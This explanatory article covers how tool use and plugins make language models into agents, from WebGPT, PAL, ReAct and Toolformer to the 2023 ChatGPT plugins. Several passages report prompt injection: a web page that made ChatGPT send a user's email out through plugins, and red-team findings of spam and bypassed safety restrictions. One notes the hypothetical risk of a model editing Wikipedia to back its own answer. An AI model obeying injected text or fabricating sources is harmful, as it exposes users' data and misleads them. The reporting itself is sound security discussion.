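# Tools and plugins that turn language models into agents

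## How a text model comes to act

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. On its own, it cannot open a web page, send an email or check the time. It becomes an *agent*, a system that works towards a goal over several steps, when other software finds the commands in the model's text, runs them and returns the results. A *tool* is a function that the model can request in this way, such as a web search, a calculator or a command that books a meeting. A *plugin* is an installable package that gives an agent new tools, written instructions, or both.

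### Predicting the next token

Before any text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, short chunks that each have a number. *Tokens*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the example sentence "The tokenizer rocks." A typical tokenizer splits it into five tokens: "The", " token", "izer", " rocks" and the full stop. Splitting it into single characters would produce 20 tokens, which would be slower to process and take more computation. Splitting it into whole words would produce four, but the model would need a huge vocabulary to cover rare words. A Claude token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, though the figure varies by language and may not hold for the newest models.

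The model takes the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, and computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs.

The model learns its probabilities in training. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining, the model is still poor at answering questions or following instructions, so developers train it further on chosen examples. People also rank alternative replies, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. The resulting model behaves like an assistant, though it still works by predicting tokens.

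A model's *context window* is all the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's question, the conversation so far, any documents, and the answer in progress. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of the four Claude models in its late-2026 line-up, or about 3.5 million characters at the older rate. But as the number of tokens in the window grows, the model recalls details less accurately, an effect that Anthropic's *Context windows* calls "context rot".

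### What prediction cannot supply

The model's knowledge stops where its training data stop. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the end of that model's knowledge. The model came out on 1 September 2026, so it already lacked information about most of that summer. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Zhao, Jin and Cheng, 2023) gives an example from the early days of ChatGPT, which could not tell a user where the film *Oppenheimer* had its global premiere because the film was newer than the training data. A model can also produce a plausible but false answer, which is worse than failing to answer. Anthropic's *The 4 Properties of AI* locates such inventions mostly in specifics such as names, dates, citations, statistics and web addresses, and a train fare is the same kind of detail.

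*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still lists precise computation among the things that models struggle with alone, along with real-time information and interaction with outside systems. Models often get sums right, and recent ones do so much more often than their predecessors. But they work by producing likely digits, which doesn't guarantee that every digit is correct. A calculator removes that uncertainty and takes very little compute.

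By default, a model keeps nothing from one session to the next. Within a conversation, it can use earlier messages only because the software resends the whole exchange with every new message. The model also cannot change anything outside the conversation. It can write a good email to the railway, but something else has to send it.

### One question, three tool calls

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's assistant, "What would two adult second-class tickets from Vienna to Zurich on 12 January 2027 cost in Canadian dollars?" The fare and exchange rate below are invented, and the layout follows Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*.

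The company's developer has written a *harness*, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, manages its context and enforces permissions. The harness offers three tools: one looks up fares, one looks up exchange rates and one calculates. Each has a name, a description in ordinary English and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs that the tool accepts. The definition of the fare tool reads:

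```json
{
  "name": "find_train_fare",
  "description": "Look up the cheapest second-class fare for a train journey. Returns the price per adult and the currency the railway charges in.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": {"type": "string", "description": "Departure city"},
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Arrival city"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Travel date, YYYY-MM-DD"}
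    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "date"]
  }
}
```

The other two definitions are similar. `get_exchange_rate` takes two currency codes, and `calculate` takes an arithmetic expression. Developers can write such definitions themselves or get them from programs that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, released in November 2024.

All three definitions go into the context window along with the customer's question. *Function calling*, a developer guide from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains that OpenAI's software inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the user's words, in a syntax the model was trained on. The definitions therefore take up space in the window, and the developer pays for them as input. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, partly for accuracy,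 and letting the model search for the rest when it needs them.

The model now predicts tokens as usual, but the likeliest continuation is a request in a fixed format, and not a sentence for the customer:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_1",
  "name": "find_train_fare",
  "input": {"from": "Vienna", "to": "Zurich", "date": "2027-01-12"}
}
```

This is a *tool call*. The model then stops, and a label on its response (`tool_use`, in Anthropic's format) indicates the reason to the harness. The tool has not run yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own", and it receives only the tool's definition and results, never its code.

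Next, the harness checks that the requested tool exists and that the inputs fit its schema. Part of this can happen earlier, while the model is still writing the request. For example, OpenAI offers a "strict" setting that, on models that support it, makes the inputs conform to the declared schema. Inputs that fit the schema can still be wrong. Anthropic warns that if a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, some of its models may guess New York, while the more capable Claude Opus is much more likely to ask. A schema check would accept the guess because "New York, NY" is a valid location.

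The Vienna request is in order. The harness queries the railway's database and wraps the reply:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_1",
  "content": "74.90 EUR per adult, second class"
}
```

The identifier shows which call the result belongs to, which matters because a model can write several calls in one response. The harness adds the call and the result to the context, then sends the model the whole context, including the tool definitions and the question.

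The model could not have asked for the exchange rate any earlier with confidence, since a train from Austria to Switzerland might have a price in euros or in francs. Now the currency is there in the context, and the model writes its second call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_2",
  "name": "get_exchange_rate",
  "input": {"from": "EUR", "to": "CAD"}
}
```

The harness returns "1 EUR = 1.6185 CAD" under the identifier `call_2` and sends the lengthened text back once more. The third call is for the sum:

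```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_3",
  "name": "calculate",
  "input": {"expression": "2 * 74.90 * 1.6185"}
}
```

The result is 242.4513. On the fourth pass the model produces ordinary prose: "Two second-class tickets from Vienna to Zurich on 12 January 2027 cost €149.80, or about 242.45 Canadian dollars." This time the response is labeled `end_turn`, and the harness shows the sentence to the customer.

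The model correctly doubled the fare itself to get €149.80; no tool returned that figure. Under the usual setting, the model's output determines whether a tool is called, so a developer who wants a call every time has to require it.

### From a loop to an agent

The customer's question took four requests to the model and three runs of a tool. In code, the harness is a short loop. While the model's response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends the text back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, refuses, or reaches a limit on length. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the AI company's servers. The company then runs the loop where the developer can't see it and pauses it after a set number of rounds.

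The order of these steps came from the model's predictions, each conditioned on the results so far. An ordinary travel website could answer the same question, but a programmer would have had to fix the order beforehand: fare first, then rate, then multiplication. Here, the second call would have named a different currency if the railway had quoted francs, and it would not have happened at all if the customer had wanted the price in euros. This flexibility is why the same loop, with other tools, can also find a fault in a program or arrange a meeting, and why developers call the combination an agent. Early examples include ReAct (2022), which alternated written reasoning with actions, and Toolformer (2023), a model trained to insert tool calls into its own text.

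The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. It reported in February 2026 that they had become more capable and reliable over the previous year but still made basic errors, which limited their use in many settings. Errors can spread through the loop because every result stays in the context and affects what follows. If the first call had returned a wrong fare, the error would have carried through the exchange rate and the multiplication to give a precise but wrong number of dollars.

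The model also has little means of checking whether a tool's output is true. In Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial for programmers, the model calls a tool named `create_calendar_event` to schedule a meeting. To keep the code short, the tool isn't connected to a calendar and returns a fixed reply, `{"event_id": "evt_123", "status": "created"}`, which the model uses to write its confirmation. A real booking could return the same text. Tool results can also be deliberately misleading, as when a web page contains sentences that the model mistakes for its user's instructions (*prompt injection*).

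### Capability, tools and permission

People often confuse three facts about an agent: how capable the model is, which tools it has, and how much it may do without asking. Suppose the travel company adds a fourth tool, `buy_ticket`, which charges the customer's card. The model is no better at choosing trains or reading timetables, but its mistakes, previously limited to what it wrote, can now include wrong purchases.

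The harness determines whether a call to `buy_ticket` charges the card at once, and the model's request may be identical either way. The harness can run every call immediately, or it can hold this one and show the customer a confirmation button. *Tool Use Concepts*, a set of notes for programmers who build on Claude, describes an automatic runner that executes each tool as soon as the model requests it. For tools that send emails, alter databases or move money, the notes advise programmers to validate the inputs and consider asking for confirmation. Programmers can also write the loop by hand and have it wait for a person's approval before every call.

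The AI company usually trains the model, the developer picks the tools, and the developer or the user sets the permissions. So when an agent buys something without asking, the reason may have more to do with how someone set its permissions than with the model's intelligence. Similarly, a customer can't tell from a model's high test score what the agent can do to their bank account.

The separation is imperfect because a more capable model can do more with the same tool. With access to a command line, for example, it can write a currency converter that no one supplied. A permission rule that lists tools by name is less restrictive when one of those tools can do almost anything a computer can do.

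### What developers have added

In 2023 Zhao and colleagues divided an agent built on a language model into planning, memory and tool use. The field has since expanded beyond these three parts, but most of the additions still use the loop above. For memory, software stores notes or past conversations outside the model and later puts the relevant parts back into the context window. For planning, the model splits a long task into steps and revises them as results arrive. A model can also direct other models through tool calls that start them and assign each a part of the work. Some agents write and run the code that trains other models. A model can also control a robot through tools that move it, such as by gripping a cup or driving to a door.

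## The first models taught to use tools, 2021 to early 2023

Pretraining gives a model little chance to learn the commands that any particular tool accepts. Between December 2021 and February 2023, researchers tried several ways to teach models these commands. Some trained a model on examples from people, others put a few worked examples in the prompt (the text the model receives), and one team had a model generate its own training examples.

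### Learning to browse from people

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One person asked why society treats certain words as "bad".

The team built a text-only web browser. At each step, software gave the model a written summary containing the question, part of the current page and a few other details, and the model replied with one command. It could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back or quote a passage. The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of what it had done. Quoting a passage saved it with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model received the question and its saved quotations,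 and wrote an answer that cited them.

GPT-3 could not do this at first because it had not been trained on the browser's commands. The researchers recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to produce the commands those people had chosen. Imitation alone was unlikely to make the model much better than the people it copied, so the researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person picked the better of two answers to the same question.

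Most of the comparisons went into training a *reward model*, a second model that reads a question and an answer and produces a score, r. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one answer scores a point higher than another, there is a 73 percent chance that people will prefer it. The researchers used these scores in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher score. People preferred the resulting answers to those of the imitation-only model 58 percent of the time. The second, simpler method was to generate 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score, which people preferred to the imitation-only model's answer 68 percent of the time. The simpler method may have done better partly because the model can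 visit many more websites in 64 attempts, and the reward model can then judge what it found. Combining the two methods added little, possibly because both rely on the same reward model, whose scores predict people's preferences less well the more strongly a method optimises for them.

The best system used the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion *parameters* (the numbers adjusted during training), and the best-of-64 method. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative because both sides cited sources and followed similar criteria, whereas many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort replies.

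An answer that people prefer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, the system's answers were true 75 percent of the time and both true and informative 54 percent of the time. It did better than plain GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, the system replied that wishes can come true through "the power of thought", apparently relying on an unreliable website. Nakano and colleagues also warned that their training rewarded citations that looked convincing, even when they presented the evidence one-sidedly.

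They let the model search and follow existing links, but not fill in forms. They pointed out that a model that could fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it.

### Handing over the arithmetic

In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) at the company AI21 Labs proposed a design that combines language models with many kinds of tools. In a MRKL system (pronounced "miracle"), a neural network called a router sends each question to the module best suited to answer it. A module might be a calculator, a currency converter, a company database or a small specialised language model. If no module fits, the question goes to a large general-purpose model. The modules are independent, so a developer can add one without damaging the others, but must then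 retrain the router.

In their experiments, Karpas and colleagues tested only whether a language model with 7 billion parameters could pick out the numbers and the operation in a question and pass them to a calculator, much as a model today fills in a tool's input schema. They left the choice between modules for a separate discussion.

After training on single-digit additions, the system used a calculator to answer every test addition correctly, with numbers of up to nine digits. GPT-3, without a calculator, had scored 25.5 percent on four-digit additions and 9.3 percent on five-digit ones. The system's success with longer numbers is less surprising given that copying a long number into a calculator is barely harder than copying a short one.

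Wording caused more trouble. A model trained on numbers written as digits got only 15.6 percent right when they were written as words in the test, although a model trained on words did well on digits. Another model, trained only on single operations, solved many two-step problems but scored about 1 percent on questions like "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8". All the errors in these tests came from the inputs the language model gave the calculator.

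Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, got round some of this by having the model write a whole program. Their method, whose name is short for "program-aided language models", needs no extra training. The prompt contains a few problems with programs that solve them, followed by a new problem, and the model continues the pattern. Suppose a theatre has 23 rows of 17 seats and has sold 358 tickets, and someone asks how many seats are empty. For this invented problem, the model might write:

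```python
rows = 23
seats_per_row = 17
tickets_sold = 358
total_seats = rows * seats_per_row
answer = total_seats - tickets_sold
```

A Python interpreter then runs the code and returns 33. The model has to work out which numbers to multiply and subtract, but it never does the arithmetic.

PAL's main rival was *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the examples include written reasoning and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering. Gao and colleagues tried both methods on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, PAL solved 72.0 percent and chain-of-thought solved 65.6 percent. When the team replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, PAL solved 61.2 percent and chain-of-thought solved 23.1 percent. The researchers compared the model's reasoning on both versions of 25 problems and found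 it nearly identical in 16, so the larger numbers had mostly caused errors in the arithmetic rather than in the plan.

The researchers also tested whether PAL's gains came from writing code or from running it in an interpreter. When the model wrote a program and predicted the output itself, it solved only 23.2 percent of the GSM8K problems, which showed that much of the gain came from the interpreter. But the interpreter could not help a model that wrote bad programs. With text-davinci-001, an OpenAI model that was weak at coding, chain-of-thought did better than PAL. PAL's advantage on GSM8K also shrank to 2.4 points when both methods generated 40 answers and took a majority vote.

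### Thought, action and observation

PAL ran its program once, after the model had finished writing it. That works when the question contains all the facts needed, but a model searching for missing facts often has to change its plan based on what it finds. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and gave it the result of each action before the next step.

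In ReAct's notation, the agent's context at step t is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the sequence of observations o and actions a so far. The model chooses its next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). ReAct adds another kind of action, a *thought*, written in ordinary language. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it becomes part of the context and can influence later steps. It might split a question into parts, note which part is finished or suggest a better search term.

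The researchers supplied a small Wikipedia tool for factual questions. The action `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of an article, `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish[answer]` ended the task. The following invented trace uses these actions to find the city where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
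|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the architect's name, then the birthplace. | `search[Sydney Opera House]` | Five sentences about the building, with no architect named |
| 2 | The article probably names the architect further down. | `lookup[architect]` | A sentence naming Jørn Utzon |
| 3 | Now I need to know where Utzon was born. | `search[Jørn Utzon]` | Five sentences, including his birth in Copenhagen |
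| 4 | That answers the question. | `finish[Copenhagen]` | None |

The researchers used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and did not retrain it for the main tests. They wrote six solved examples for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true. To measure what reasoning and acting each contributed, they also made versions of the examples with either the actions or the thoughts removed.

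They also tried two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the agent has to do things like find a sheet of paper and examine it under a desk lamp. In WebShop, it has to buy a product that meets a customer's requirements from a catalogue of 1.18 million items. Reasoning alone can't complete either kind of task, so the comparison there was with acting alone. The results, in percent, were:

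| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers | FEVER, correct verdicts | ALFWorld, tasks completed | WebShop, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | n/a | n/a |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

ReAct's gains on factual questions were small, and reasoning alone scored slightly higher on HotpotQA. Combining ReAct with a majority vote over several chains of reasoning gave the best prompting results, 35.1 percent on HotpotQA and 64.6 percent on FEVER. Systems trained specifically for these tests scored 67.5 and 89.5 percent.

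The two methods differed more in how they failed than in how often. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of the failures under reasoning alone and none under ReAct. But 47 percent of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23 percent followed searches that returned nothing useful.

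The household and shopping results were stronger, but the ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57 percent across all six. In WebShop, it beat a system trained on 1,012 human demonstrations, which completed 29.1 percent of tasks, but fell short of human experts, who completed 59.6 percent. Robotics researchers had already used language models to choose a robot's next action, as in SayCan (2022), but without ReAct's free-form written reasoning.

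Later work disputed the reason for ReAct's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance in ALFWorld mainly to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task being tested, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, can disrupt the method. Similarity can't fully explain the original gap between 45 percent for acting alone and 71 percent for ReAct, since the acting-alone prompts used the same examples with the thoughts removed. But Yao and colleagues wrote separate examples for each type of household task, so there is good reason to doubt that ReAct would also reach 71 percent on unfamiliar types.

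The format has lasted. Hu and colleagues call it a canonical control loop for tool use through prompting, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper about industrial 3D printing, still describes the same cycle of thought, action and observation.

Yao and colleagues found that smaller models struggled to learn ReAct from a prompt. The 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did worse with it than with any of the alternatives. Fine-tuning on just 3,000 successful ReAct attempts reversed the order, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model using any prompting method.

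### Toolformer's filter

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) found a way to produce such examples with very little human work. The team, mostly at Meta, used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator for the four basic operations, a translator into English, and a calendar that returned the current date.

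The procedure starts with ordinary text from the web. For each tool, people write a short prompt with a few example sentences that contain calls, such as a sentence about Joe Biden's birthplace with a question about it inserted just before "Scranton". GPT-J then computes the probability that a call would begin at each position in a new text. Software keeps the positions where this probability exceeds a threshold, up to a fixed number, and GPT-J generates several calls for each one. Software runs all the calls and collects the results.

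Many of these calls are useless, so the next step is to filter them. A call survives only if its result makes the text that follows easier to predict. The measure is the model's *loss*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that really come next. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, … and a candidate call at position i, the loss is

L(z) = −Σₜ wₜ · log P(xᵢ₊ₜ | z, x₁, …, xᵢ₊ₜ₋₁)

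where t counts 0, 1, 2 and so on from the position of the call, and z is whatever extra text software places in front of the passage. The weights wₜ are in the proportions 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, scaled to add up to 1, and are zero from then on. Only the next five tokens count, which favours calls that come right where the information is needed.

Schick and colleagues compared three versions of z:

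L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = min{ L(nothing), L(call without its result) }

They kept the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold chosen for each tool. The call without its result is there because the wording of a call can itself be a hint. If writing "23 * 17" is enough to make the model expect a three-digit number, the calculator shouldn't get the credit.

Take the sentence "The theatre has 23 rows of 17 seats, so it holds 391 people when full." GPT-J proposes the call `Calculator(23 * 17)` just before "391", and the calculator returns 391. All the probabilities here are invented. Suppose that the next five tokens are "391", " people", " when", " full" and the full stop, and that the last four have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.80 whatever z contains. With natural logarithms and the weights above, those four add 0.52 to every loss. Only the probability of "391" changes:

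| Text placed in front | Probability of "391" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.333 × 3.91 + 0.52 = 1.82 |
| The call without its result | 0.03 | 0.333 × 3.51 + 0.52 = 1.69 |
| The call with its result | 0.90 | 0.333 × 0.11 + 0.52 = 0.56 |

L⁻ is the smaller of the first two losses, 1.69, and L⁺ is 0.56. The difference is 1.13, which is above the threshold of 1.0, so the filter keeps the call. A calendar call at the same place would return a date, which would barely change the probability of "391". The difference would be close to zero, so the filter would remove the call.

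In examples from the experiment, the filter worked reasonably well. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure in the text, scored 2.08. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23, a meaningless calculation that scored −0.02. But a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92, although it returned an irrelevant passage about a pop song. This can happen because the filter measures whether a result helps the model predict the text, which is only roughly the same as whether the result is useful.

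Finally, software put the surviving calls and their results back into the original texts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-J on the resulting texts. Including the calls did no measurable harm to the model's ordinary predictions compared with fine-tuning on the same texts without them. In use, the model writes until it produces the arrow that comes before a result. Software then pauses the model, runs the call, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

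Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with its own performance when they blocked tool calls, and with GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. Scores are in percent:

| Test | Main tool used | Calls blocked | Calls allowed | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, missing facts | Question answering | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv, arithmetic problems | Calculator | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Dateset, questions about dates | Calendar | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
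| TriviaQA, general knowledge | Wikipedia search | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

The calculator and the calendar let the model compete with much larger ones. Wikipedia search helped less, partly because the search engine was simple and often returned poor matches. Calls to the translation tool improved the score in every language tested, but in German, Chinese and Arabic the fine-tuned model still did worse than the original GPT-J, apparently because the additional training on web text had made it worse at those languages.

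The abstract describes a model "trained to decide which APIs to call", an API being a way for one program to use another. There is less evidence that the model decided well when to call them. In the main tests, the researchers started a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens. Under the usual rule of taking the most likely token, the model called a tool on only 8.5 percent of the questions in another test, WebQuestions, and gained almost nothing. With the looser rule, it called a tool on every question, and its score rose from 19.3 to 26.3 percent.

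The method also needed a large enough model. The team repeated it with three of the tools on four versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The versions with 124 and 355 million parameters did about as well without tools as with them, though Wikipedia search helped somewhat. Clear gains appeared only at around 775 million parameters.

### Where the early systems failed

Toolformer could not have answered the question about train tickets from Vienna to Zurich. The exchange-rate call depended on the currency in the fare tool's reply, and Toolformer's training data had no examples of one tool's output serving as another's input, because Schick and colleagues had generated the calls for each tool separately. Their tests also allowed only one call per question. Some test questions concerned facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. The sensible approach was to get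 the date from the calendar and then ask about that date, but Toolformer used the calendar for only 0.2 percent of these questions.

WebGPT could take up to 100 actions on a question, but all of them took place in one browser and served one kind of answer. Yao and colleagues limited ReAct to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, both tests of factual questions, because more steps did not improve its results. They also noted that complicated tasks with many possible actions need more examples, which could easily exceed the context windows of the time.

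Adding a new tool to these early systems took human work. WebGPT would have needed new demonstrations, and MRKL a retrained router. Toolformer would have needed a new prompt, another round of filtering and more fine-tuning. The filtering could be so wasteful that more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. ReAct and PAL could use a new tool without training, but someone still had to write worked examples of its use. The extra work became a serious obstacle in 2023, when ChatGPT plugins began to connect a popular model to other companies' services. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers responded by training models on thousands of real services, as in ToolLLM, or by retrieving a service's current documentation at the moment of use, as in Gorilla. Today a short definition, like the one for the fare tool, is usually enough.

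None of these systems recovered well from its own mistakes. If a PAL program crashed or used the wrong formula, the model got no feedback, although Gao and colleagues noted that software could run the code in stages and return the results. Toolformer could not rephrase a search that had failed. ReAct showed the model its failures, but the model sometimes repeated the same request. Reflexion (2023) had the model write a critique of a failed attempt and read it before the next one. Hu and colleagues report that since 2024 researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which a model's failed calls help to train it.

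## ChatGPT plugins and why they were withdrawn, 2023 to 2024

The research systems of 2021 to early 2023 used a few tools that the systems' developers had chosen and prepared. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to tools from other companies, which it called plugins. A company could offer a plugin by writing two short files, without supplying demonstrations or retraining the model. The system lasted just over a year, and OpenAI later reused the name for a different design.

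### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), lists twelve companies with plugins ready on the first day. Expedia and KAYAK covered travel; Instacart, Klarna and Shopify covered shopping; and OpenTable covered restaurants. Wolfram did calculations, Slack handled workplace messages, and Zapier linked ChatGPT to other apps. The other three were FiscalNote, Milo and Speak. Access began with a small number of developers and paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

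OpenAI supplied two plugins of its own. One was a text-only web browser, which OpenAI credited to WebGPT and similar research. It searched through Bing and could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so like WebGPT it could not submit forms. The other was a code interpreter, which ran the model's Python code in a sealed environment without internet access. OpenAI also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which a company could run on its own servers to let ChatGPT search its files, notes or emails.

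To make a plugin, a company needed an API that the model could call. It then wrote a *manifest*, a short file that introduced the plugin. For an invented railway, and leaving out the logo and contact details, a manifest in OpenAI's format might read:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "v1",
  "name_for_human": "Alpine Trains",
  "name_for_model": "alpine_trains",
  "description_for_human": "Find train fares across the Alps.",
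  "description_for_model": "Looks up second-class train fares between two cities. Use it when the user asks what a train journey costs.",
  "api": {"url": "/openapi.yaml"},
  "auth": {"type": "none"}
}
```

The `api` line points to the second file, a description of the service in OpenAPI, a standard format for documenting web services so that software can read them. It lists each operation and the inputs it accepts. The railway's file would include something like this:

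```yaml
paths:
  /fares:
    get:
      operationId: findTrainFare
      summary: Cheapest second-class fare for a journey
      parameters:
        - {name: from, in: query, required: true, schema: {type: string}}
        - {name: to, in: query, required: true, schema: {type: string}}
        - {name: date, in: query, required: true, schema: {type: string}}
```

The fare tool for the Vienna journey required the same three inputs. At the start of a conversation, the user chose which plugins to switch on, and ChatGPT's software put their documentation into the model's context. The model could then write a call to the railway's service and read the reply, as in any tool loop.

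Plugins divided the work in a new way. In the Vienna example, one developer wrote the tool definitions and the harness. With plugins, OpenAI ran the harness, an outside company wrote the tool and its description, and the user chose which tools to combine. A third party therefore wrote part of the text that the model read.

### The argument over connecting a model to the internet

OpenAI argued that plugins would make ChatGPT more trustworthy as well as more useful, because a model that looks facts up can cite its sources and users can check them. But OpenAI warned in its launch post that plugins could take harmful or unintended actions and help people commit fraud. Before the release, testers who deliberately tried to misuse plugins found that, without safeguards, plugins could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent or spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information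 sent to them. OpenAI said it had used these findings to restrict risky behaviour, show users more clearly when a plugin was operating, and release the system gradually.

The post described third-party plugins as a "safety-first method" of connecting models to the outside world. There is some logic in this, because a plugin offered only the operations its maker had listed. Code in the interpreter could do almost anything a program can, so OpenAI cut off its internet access. But the protection depended on what a plugin's operations did, and Zapier's purpose was to pass requests on to other apps. Willison (2023) recorded in *4 posts tagged "chatgpt-plugins"* that by May 2023 a security researcher had used text on a web page to make ChatGPT read a user's email and send it out through two plugins.

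The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, objected to the whole idea of plugins in its *AI Safety Newsletter #1*. One well-known proposal for controlling very capable AI systems is to keep them in a "box", where they can only produce text and a person has to carry out any action. The newsletter argued that plugins directly contradicted this proposal and would give future autonomous systems easy access to the real world. It also described a more immediate danger. People already knew prompts that got round GPT-4's refusals, and plugins could let a model act on dangerous knowledge as well as share it. Less careful developers could also connect the same plugins to other models, such as GPT-4chan, which was trained on posts from the message board 4chan.

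The worry about other models was well founded, since nothing in a manifest or an OpenAPI file ties it to GPT-4, and OpenAI hoped its format would help lead to an open standard. The argument about the box is harder to apply to 2023, because WebGPT and ReAct had already let models act through software. Plugins made such connections an ordinary feature of a consumer product, and the newsletter's main concern was the precedent this set for more capable systems.

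The newsletter also argued that competition was overriding caution. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, which gave the model access to more than 5,000 apps. The Center for AI Safety thought OpenAI's decision had probably pressured Anthropic to go ahead. The timing fits, but a week is little time to plan and build such a connection, so Anthropic may have started earlier. The newsletter offered no evidence that rivalry had caused OpenAI's release.

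Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also criticized the release, questioned how much it had changed. Developers could already call GPT-4 from any Python program through OpenAI's API and feed the results back. If GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to other software, he reasoned, the API had already created that danger.

A commenter replied that this was wrong because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 itself to use plugins. An outside developer could only describe a tool in the prompt. If the model misinterpreted the description, it would keep making the same mistake, because the developer could not adjust its parameters. Asked whether OpenAI had said this, the commenter admitted to inferring it, partly because plugins would not work otherwise. The other evidence was a blog post by Stephen Wolfram, whose company had made one of the first plugins, and a label in ChatGPT that read "An experimental model that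 knows when and how to use plugins". Mowshowitz revised his post to accept that plugins were substantially stronger than what developers could improvise, but he still doubted that the underlying change was large.

Mowshowitz's original point shows that plugins did not create the ability to act, since a competent programmer could have built the same loop. But the total risk also depends on how many people use such a loop and how carefully, and a ChatGPT subscriber could now connect a model to an email account without writing any code. If the commenter is right, OpenAI's version was also more reliable than an outsider's. The evidence for that was indirect in March, but in June OpenAI announced that it had trained new models to call tools, and it sold developers access to them. Less than three months after plugins were announced, outsiders could therefore buy much of whatever advantage such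 training had given OpenAI's own product.

### Why few plugins found regular users

Expectations were high at first. On launch day, Willison (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* that the feature could "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cited an estimate from a working paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, that tools of this kind would raise the share of jobs potentially exposed to language models from 14 to 46 percent. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated what the technology might make possible and did not try to predict whether people would use it.

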